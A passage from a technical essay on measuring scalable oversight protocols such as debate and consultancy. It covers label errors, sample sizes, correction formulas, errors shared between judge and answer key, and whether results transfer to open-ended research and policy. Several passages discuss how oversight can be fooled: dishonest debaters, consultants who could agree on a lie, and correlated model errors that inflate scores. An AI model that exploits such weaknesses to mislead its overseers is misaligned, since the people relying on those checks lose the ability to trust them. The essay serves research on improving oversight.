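Random errors don't create a gap where there is none. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* describes the same pattern in epidemiology, where random misclassification makes real effects harder to detect but is not expected to produce more false positives. The main drawback of random errors is that the experimenter needs more items to detect a real gap.

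### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose the experimenter tests each protocol on its own set of items and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the expected scores are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, each protocol needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

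items. To allow for wrong labels, the experimenter enters the shrunken scores instead of the true accuracies. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* uses the same substitution to plan a clinical trial whose outcomes a program reads from patients' notes.

The table applies this to protocols with true accuracies of 60 and 70 percent. The last column gives the number needed if both protocols judge the same items and their verdicts differ on 20 percent of them.

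| Wrong labels | Expected scores | Items for each protocol, separate sets | Items in one shared set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% and 70% | 356 | 150 |
| 5% | 59% and 68% | 450 | 190 |
| 10% | 58% and 66% | 580 | 240 |
| 20% | 56% and 62% | 1,050 | 430 |
| 30% | 54% and 58% | 2,410 | 970 |

There are too few replicated claims for two separate sets, which would need 712 claims even with perfect labels. SCORE produced 274 and six earlier projects produced 190, for a total of 464. A shared set would use nearly all 464 if 20 percent of the labels were wrong. SCORE's claims also come from only 164 papers. If the results for two claims from the same paper had a correlation of 0.5, the 274 claims would provide only as much information as about 205 independent ones.

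### Why shared items help

As with unsettled conjectures, only the items on which the two protocols lead to different verdicts affect the gap. In the example, the better protocol alone is right on 15 percent of the items and the worse one alone on 5 percent. With 20 percent wrong labels, these shares appear to be 13 and 7 percent. If the verdicts differ on a share $d$ of the items and the expected gap in scores is $\delta$, the number of shared items needed is about

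$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives an equivalent formula and applies it to 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. Using shared questions reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns against taking the result from a calculator designed for separate samples and multiplying it by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. In one example, doing this with three of five common tools gives 515 questions, when the right number is 1,028.

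An AI judge can assess the same item under both protocols without remembering its first verdict. A person will remember, so the experimenter needs different people for each protocol, and differences between those people add noise.

AI judges can also repeat each verdict several times. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), collecting ten answers instead of one to each of 198 questions reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that randomness in models' answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, so repetition can help a lot. Repetition doesn't correct for wrong labels, because the same wrong label applies every time.

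Testing several protocols requires still more items, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. An experimenter who makes three comparisons and divides the 5 percent threshold among them needs about a third more items. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of human judges who discussed a debate in groups rose from 52 to 63 percent, but the p-value was 0.118 after a correction for multiple tests. The gain may be real, but the sample was too small to tell.

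### Correcting a score for a known error rate

If the experimenter knows $e$, solving the first formula for $a$ turns a measured score $p$ into an estimate of the true accuracy:

$$\hat a = \frac{p-e}{1-2e}.$$

With $e = 0.2$, this correction turns scores of 56 and 62 percent back into 60 and 70 percent. It requires $e$ to be below one half, and it assumes that the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the true answer or on whether the judge is right. The human reviewers in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that the errors in common test sets were mostly systematic, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

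With hidden tests, for example, the label error rate depends on the true answer. Suppose correct programs always pass, 20 percent of wrong programs also pass, and half the programs are correct. Suppose also that, compared with debate, consultancy makes the judge 10 points more accurate on correct programs and 12 points less accurate on wrong ones, so its true accuracy is 1 point lower. When accuracy is scored against the test results, the 10-point gain is unchanged but the 12-point loss shrinks to 7.2 points, so consultancy appears to be 1.4 points better.

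Rogan and Gladen published a more general correction in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect diagnostic test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to answers graded by an AI model, and it also works for verdicts scored against imperfect labels. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the label marks a right verdict as right, and $q_0$ the probability that it marks a wrong verdict as wrong. Then

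$$\hat a = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

The experimenter estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ by checking some of the labels. If the score comes from $n$ items, and the check covers $m_1$ right verdicts and $m_0$ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected accuracy is about

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat a)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat a^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

A score of 62 percent on 1,000 items has a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 3 points. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are both known to be 0.8, the corrected accuracy is 70 percent, plus or minus 5 points. If the experimenter instead estimated those values from 100 right and 100 wrong verdicts, the interval grows to plus or minus 11 points. The correction does not reduce the number of items needed. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) notes that dividing by the shrinkage factor restores the size of an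 effect but not the statistical power lost to noise.

Using one error rate for both sides of a comparison can be misleading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI models grade two other models' answers to exam questions and measured each grader by $J = q_0+q_1-1$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose marks carry no information. On biology questions, one grader had a $J$ of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. A correction that assumed equal error rates on these questions could favor the wrong model with high confidence.

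### An oversight study with a flawed answer key

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) estimated how much incorrect labels limited their results. People who had read a short story argued about a question on it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between two answers. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). With samples of that size, a true gap of 10 points would be statistically significant only about half the time.

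After each debate, the debaters rated the answer the dataset marked as correct. They called it arguable in 10 percent of cases and more likely wrong than right in 3 percent. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5 percent, which corresponds to an $e$ of 7.5 percent. The simple correction would then raise accuracy to 90 percent for debate and 78 percent for consultancy, and widen the gap to about 12 points.

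That correction may go too far. The researchers told judges to pick the answer the question's author had marked correct, so a judge could sometimes match a wrong label by guessing what the author had in mind. Bad questions accounted for 13 percent of the judges' mistakes in debates and 4 percent in consultancies. Those percentages represent about three mistakes in debates and one in consultancies, too few to show whether wrong labels affected one protocol more than the other.

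### When the judge and the label share an error

Wrong labels can also make a judge look better than it is. If $c$ is the share of items on which the judge and the label are both wrong, they agree on those items, and the score is

$$a - e + 2c.$$

If a judge is 70 percent accurate, 20 percent of the labels are wrong, and the judge's errors are independent of the label errors, then $c = 0.06$ and the judge scores 62 percent. If the judge is instead wrong on every mislabelled item, $c = 0.2$ and the score is 90 percent. The score exceeds the true accuracy whenever the judge is wrong on more than half of the mislabelled items.

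Shared errors can reverse a comparison. Suppose debate is 70 percent accurate, with errors unrelated to the labels, and scores 62 percent against those labels. Consultancy is 60 percent accurate, but the consultant comes from the same family as the model that produced the labels. It leads the judge to the wrong verdict on three quarters of the mislabelled items. Then $c = 0.15$, and consultancy scores 70 percent. Testing more items would not correct the ranking and would make the experimenter more confident in it.

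This could happen with hidden tests if one model writes the tests and a related model defends the program, because both may overlook the same unusual input. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect when one model's answers are used as the key for grading other models. The key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, and in some cases the overstatement was largest for models from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. An AI-made key is therefore least suitable for testing oversight of a model stronger than the one that made the key.

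Using another company's model may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies on one benchmark, about the same as between different versions of Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

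Medical researchers face the same problem when they assess a new test against an imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a new test detects 80 percent of cases and the reference test detects 50 percent. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96 percent. According to *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests is strongly biased only when one shares many errors with the reference and the other shares none. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports that several correction methods all performed poorly on data with shared errors. Experimenters therefore need some labels from a source that does not share the judge's errors.

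### Checking labels, and collecting more of them

Experts can check a random sample of labels to estimate the error rate, as the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* did with 100 statements. To compare two protocols on the same items, they need to check only the labels on which the verdicts differ, which is 30 of the 150 in the example. This removes the effect of label errors, including shared ones, on the gap between the protocols, provided the experts are right and don't know which protocol produced which verdict. Estimating how accurate either protocol is still takes a random sample.

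Even 30 checks can take a lot of work. OpenAI used five engineers for each task when it audited SWE-bench Pro. Checking the result of a replication may require a second, larger study. An audit also can't supply a missing label, such as whether an open conjecture is true.

Another option is to collect several labels for each item and take the majority. If three labellers are each wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong 10.4 percent of the time. If each protocol is tested on its own set of items, it then needs about 590 items instead of 1,050, but about 1,770 labels instead of 1,050. Collecting several labels per item makes sense when items are scarce, as with replicated claims. When new items are easy to find, labelling more items once each takes fewer labels.

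The labellers' errors also have to be independent. As with correlated forecasting questions, $k$ labellers whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ are worth only $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, so they were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, so no vote among them could have corrected those labels.

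For replications, the experimenter can also score the judge under several criteria for success, as SCORE did for its claims. A judge who predicted that every paper would replicate would be right about 75 percent of the time under SCORE's most lenient criterion and 29 percent under its strictest. A protocol that only made the judge more sceptical would therefore look better as the criterion became stricter. One protocol's lead over another is more convincing if it holds under every criterion, though the criteria are not separate evidence because they all use the same data. Van Aert and colleagues also combined each original study with its replication, using methods that correct for bias in the original, and found a significant effect in 59.2 to 81.3 percent of cases, depending on the method. The experimenter should name one main criterion before seeing the labels, to avoid choosing the one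 that favours a preferred protocol.

### A few sound labels and many cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of sound labels to correct the result from a large set of cheap ones. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply it to the evaluation of AI models, with people supplying the sound labels and AI the cheap ones. To compare two protocols, let $D$ be 1 on an item where only the second protocol is right, −1 where only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. Let $\tilde D$ be the same quantity according to the cheap label. With the formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimated gap is

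$$\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{other items}}\tilde D \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{checked items}}\left(D-\lambda\tilde D\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of items with sound labels, $U$ is the number of other items, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the cheap labels get.

In an example with $\lambda = 1$, the error-prone labels show a gap of 6 points on 900 items. On another 100 items, chosen at random, they show a gap of 5 points and the sound labels show 9. The error-prone labels understated the gap by 4 points there, so adding 4 to 6 gives an estimate of 10 points for all items. This works even if the judge and the error-prone labels share errors, because comparing the two sets of labels on the 100 items measures the total effect of the errors directly.

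The more accurate the cheap labels are, the fewer items need checking. In the example where verdicts differ on 20 percent of items, an unlimited supply of cheap labels with 20 percent random errors would make 100 checked items as informative as about 150. With 5 percent random errors, the same 100 items would be as informative as about 500.

Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean* that with very few sound labels, PPI++, a common version of prediction-powered inference that chooses $\lambda$ from the data, can do worse than ignoring the less reliable labels. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed well where a correction with one shared error rate failed. But the checked items must be a random sample. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the checked items differ from the rest, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the error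 rates are the same in both groups.

Sometimes no expert can give the right answer, but specialists can rule out wrong ones. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such partial labels to measure a model's accuracy on questions with $K$ possible answers. For each question, they pick one answer at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is right. If the specialist rejects it, the question gets a partial label. If the model avoids the rejected answer on a share $q$ of these questions, its estimated accuracy is

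$$\hat A = (K-1)q - (K-2).$$

Suppose each question has four possible answers and a specialist rejects one. If a model avoids the rejected answer on 90 percent of questions, its estimated accuracy is 70 percent. At that accuracy, about 3.9 partial labels give as precise an estimate as one full label. Yin and colleagues also show how to combine the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one. The method assumes that specialists never reject a correct answer.

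## Whether results carry over to open-ended tasks

Sound labels and a large enough sample can establish that a protocol helps judges on proofs, code, forecasts or replications. But people want oversight mostly for work that nobody can label, such as company strategy, public policy or the direction of a research programme. An experimenter who recommends debate for that work because it succeeded on labelled tasks needs five premises:

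1. The protocol improved the judges' verdicts, and did not just lead them to trust a model that happened to be right.
2. Whatever made it work is also present in the open-ended task.
3. The judge can still do their part, such as checking a critic's objection.
4. The models argue as honestly when nobody will ever learn the answer.
5. The open-ended question has better and worse answers.

Experiments with labels can test the first premise. The others need separate support, and the last is only partly true of some questions. For example, two people who agree on every effect of a tax may still disagree about introducing it because they care about different groups. A protocol could help them check the predicted effects, but finding errors will not settle which groups should matter more.

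### Easy to label, easy to oversee?

Experimenters chose these four domains because the correct answers can be established, but that may also make the domains easy to oversee. If a critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can check by tracing a few lines of code, and if the claim is true, the program is wrong. The judge has no such direct way to check a claim that a research plan neglects a promising alternative, and even if the claim is true, the plan may still be the best available. Every plan has weaknesses of this kind, so the judge has to decide how much each one matters.

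The results of Elasky and colleagues give this objection some support, because debate helped only in the pairings where the judge routinely checked the answer. If debate depends on such checks, it may fail wherever the judge cannot make them. Elasky and colleagues treat transfer to fuzzier tasks as a hypothesis that their experiments do not test.

Splitting the task into parts may not remove the difficulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment. Splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper calls it an open question how far that holds for AI alignment research.

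The objection can be put as a formula. Let $s$ be the share of questions in a domain that one checkable fact can settle. If a protocol adds $g$ points of accuracy on those questions and $h$ points on the others, its average gain is

$$s\,g + (1-s)\,h.$$

On proofs and code, $s$ is high, so the measured gain depends mostly on $g$. The gain on policy depends mostly on $h$, because $s$ is low there, and experiments on proofs and code hardly measure $h$.

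### Three replies

One reply is that the judge never sees the proof checker, the hidden tests or the outcome, and must rely on the arguments alone, as an overseer of a policy would. This shows that the experiment measures more than the checker, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a judge without access to the tests can still trace a program by hand.

The test domains differ in how often a single fact can settle a question. One false step ruins a proof, but no single fact settles whether a party will win an election. A judge of forecasts has to weigh incomplete evidence, and a judge of replications has to weigh sample size against plausibility. Both tasks are closer to judging a policy than checking a proof is. Experimenters can use these differences to estimate $g$, the gain from debate on questions that one fact can settle, and $h$, the gain on other questions. Suppose debate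 adds 13 points on code, where one fact can settle 80 percent of the questions, and 8 points on forecasts, where one fact can settle 30 percent. If $g$ and $h$ are the same in both domains, then $g$ is 15 and $h$ is 5. Debate should then add about 6 points on a set of policy questions of which one fact can settle 10 percent. This method makes the strong assumption that $g$ and $h$ stay constant across domains, and someone would have to read a sample of the questions to estimate $s$, the share that one fact can settle.

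The last reply is that consistent results across domains are stronger evidence than success in one. A protocol that does best on code may be exploiting something specific to code. If it also does best on proofs, forecasts and replications, the explanation must be something all four share, and they share little. But all four have answers that someone can eventually establish, so agreement among them weakens the objection without refuting it. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the same models argue and judge in every domain, because the ranking of protocols may then reflect those models.

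### Do rankings agree across tasks?

None of the experiments described so far compared the same protocols in all four domains. The closest evidence comes from sets of exam and reading questions, which are more alike than proofs and forecasts are.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran six protocols on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. Judges did better with debate than unaided when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate had a small advantage or none.

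A newer comparison found less agreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed a protocol in which two consultants who gave different answers look for the point their disagreement depends on. After each turn, either may switch to the other's answer. The researchers compared this with debate, in which neither may switch, and with two consultants who write separately. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o mini as the judge on three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions.

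| Consultants | Questions | Disagreement resolution | Debate | Two separate consultants | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPQA | 67.5% | 63.9% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | SuperGPQA | 64.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Humanity's Last Exam | 38.6% | 34.7% | 58.0% | 11.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | GPQA | 77.2% | 69.2% | 66.7% | 22.8% |
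| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | SuperGPQA | 66.2% | 41.7% | 52.8% | 18.1% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Humanity's Last Exam | 58.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% | 17.5% |

With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, each of the three protocols came first on one set, second on another and last on the third. With GLM and Kimi, disagreement resolution always came first. Some of the changes in order may be due to chance, since each set had only 72 to 153 questions. The 23-point lead of separate consultants over debate on Humanity's Last Exam is probably too large to be due to chance.

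The judge scored lowest when working alone, but this comparison is not very informative because the unaided judge had to choose among all the options. With consultants, the judge could score 50 percent by tossing a coin between their two answers, since Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one consultant was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge scored below 50 percent after debates between either pair of consultants.

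Disagreement resolution's high scores also come more from the consultants than from the judge. The consultants reached agreement on at least 96 percent of the questions, and the judge then adopted their answer almost every time. Jiang and colleagues assume the consultants are generally honest. If the consultants agreed on a lie, this judge would presumably accept it too, so the result does not satisfy the first premise.

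Other results conflict as well. Jiang and colleagues found that two separate consultants beat debate in 8 of the 12 comparisons they made with two judges. In Elasky and colleagues' code experiments, consultancy still did worse than debate even with a second consultant. The debates differed in that Elasky's critic could agree with the answer.

Studies with human judges have not settled whether results carry over to open-ended tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several ways of helping people judge an AI model's answers in fields they knew little about, and none beat open consultancy. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit of debate carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. However, the p-value for that rise was 1.0, so it is no evidence of transfer.

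### Training on tasks with checkable answers

Transfer also matters for training. If practice on checkable tasks made models better at uncheckable ones, developers could train both judges and advisers on tasks with plentiful labels. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured this transfer by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 prompts of either competition mathematics or open-ended conversation. The reward came either from a program that compared the final answer with the correct one or from a reward model, which scores responses by what people tend to prefer.

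| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with the checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with the reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, with the reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On two conversation benchmarks, training on checkable mathematics produced 45 and 71 percent of the gain that training on conversation produced. More checkable training would probably not have made up the difference, since an earlier model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on these benchmarks. Models trained on conversation did about as well on mathematics and code as those trained on mathematics.

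This is encouraging for a judge trained on proofs, such as the one that learned from Lean's labels and then did better on outside proof benchmarks. But Yin and colleagues trained models to answer questions, not to judge answers. Their open-ended tasks each called for a single reply to a user, which another AI model graded. A higher score means the grader preferred the reply, but the preferred reply to a question of strategy may be wrong.

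### Research that the original authors rejected

Research is the open-ended task with the most direct evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of a paper that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but was not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The original authors, who had spent months on the question, graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

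The experiment covered two papers, one on how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them, and the other on how to detect when new tabular data differ from the data a model usually handles. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 to spend on calls to the model and a separate budget for computing. It did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors still rejected both of the papers it wrote, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

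The agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to the ones the authors had first tried, but discarded them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the second study, the agent tried a handful of signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". A run of the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way.

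In the case studies, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later named. But the reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. This fits the objection above, because a critic of open-ended work can find real flaws without helping anyone decide which ones matter.

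The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. An oversight experiment on research therefore needs good papers as well as bad ones to test a reviewer's judgement.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Newer models may do better. The study measured how well agents do research, not how well anyone oversees it, so it does not show that debate or critique would fail. But an earlier agent with a similar set-up had built and released a phone app on its own, and these agents were skilled at checkable work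 but still fell short on the open-ended part. The same gap appears on a smaller scale in code, where maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

### Artificial problems and proofs about protocols

Some researchers would avoid the extrapolation by using artificial problems, which can be any size. Experiments with labels cover only problems small enough for someone to settle. One design gives each question a network of possible arguments and defines the true answer as what the judge would conclude after seeing all of them. Tiny models learn to win debates by choosing which arguments to reveal.

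Suppose there is one argument for a claim, with weight 3, and three against it, each with weight 2. The full set favours rejection by 6 to 3. If each debater may reveal only one argument, the judge sees a weight of 3 for the claim and 2 against it, and wrongly accepts it. If each debater has three turns, the judge sees all the arguments and rejects the claim. An experimenter can generate networks with thousands of arguments to find the size at which a protocol starts to fail, and each trial takes little compute because the models are small.

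The result depends on whether the artificial networks resemble real disputes, and nobody yet knows what a realistic network of arguments about policy looks like. One check is whether protocols rank in the same order on the artificial problems as on real tasks with known answers, which the four domains could supply. Nobody has yet shown that the rankings match for debate.

Mathematical theory can also cover problems of any size. Researchers have proved that under some debate protocols an efficient procedure needs only a few human judgements to catch a dishonest model. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), these proofs require the task to be written as a computation that occasionally uses a human judgement, and whatever the human answers is defined as correct. Few people could write a question of strategy in that form. If the human misjudges how much an experiment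 matters, the mistake is counted as correct. Kenton and colleagues add that the guarantees apply only to debaters who have finished training against the judge, while most experiments use models that have not been trained to debate.

If its assumptions hold, theory can rule out some failures, such as a dishonest model winning by making its argument too long to check. Experiments are still needed to test whether those assumptions hold for real judges and models.

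### Predicting the ranking on a domain left out

The four domains allow a direct test of whether results carry over, at least among themselves:

1. Choose four protocols, and fix the judge, the advisers, the instructions and the measure of success.
2. Rank the protocols on three of the domains.
3. Average the ranks, and publish the resulting order as a prediction for the fourth domain.
4. Run the protocols on the fourth domain and compare.

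Four protocols can finish in $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ orders, so the chance of a full match by luck is 1 in 24. If one pair of neighbours is allowed to swap places, the chance rises to 4 in 24, so such a match is weak evidence. Including a protocol that is bound to lose also makes the test easier to pass by luck. If everyone knows that the unaided judge will come last, only the other three places are in doubt, and the chance of a full match by luck rises to 1 in 6.

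The results of Jiang and colleagues show how such a test can fail. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants and GPT-4o mini as the judge, and leaving out the unaided judge, averaging the protocols' ranks on any two question sets predicts the exact reverse of their order on the third. Each protocol came first once, second once and last once, so a good average on two sets guarantees a bad place on the third, and the three failures are not independent. With GLM and Kimi, the same method predicts the winner every time but never the full order.

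A prediction may also fail because the samples are small. Suppose the true order of the protocols is the same in every domain and was predicted correctly, but each domain has so few items that any two neighbouring protocols come out in the right order only 80 percent of the time. The chance that all three neighbouring pairs come out in the right order is then roughly $0.8^3$, or 51 percent. The experimenter should therefore predict the gaps in accuracy as well as the order, and treat protocols with nearly equal scores as tied.

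The choice of domain to leave out also matters. Predicting results on code from a set that includes proofs is fairly easy to justify, because a judge can locate errors in both. Predicting results on replications or forecasts is a harder test, and closer to moving from labelled tasks to policy. An experimenter can leave out each domain in turn, but the four predictions share most of their data, so they are not four independent tests.

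If the predictions prove correct, the next step is to test a fifth domain without a mechanical answer key, such as research graded by shadow evaluation. Judges who have not studied the question would rule on each paper under each protocol, and the original authors' grades would serve as labels. With the setup Kirgis and colleagues used, a hundred papers would cost up to $300,000 in model calls and take days of each author's time.

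Ordinary peer review would be cheaper but less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each paper has a right decision and both committees err independently at the same rate $e$, then $2e(1-e) = 0.25$ and $e$ is about 15 percent. Labels with that error rate would shrink the measured gap between two protocols by about 30 percent. Even the original authors' grades would extend the test only to research that human experts can judge, which leaves out the research where people will most need oversight.
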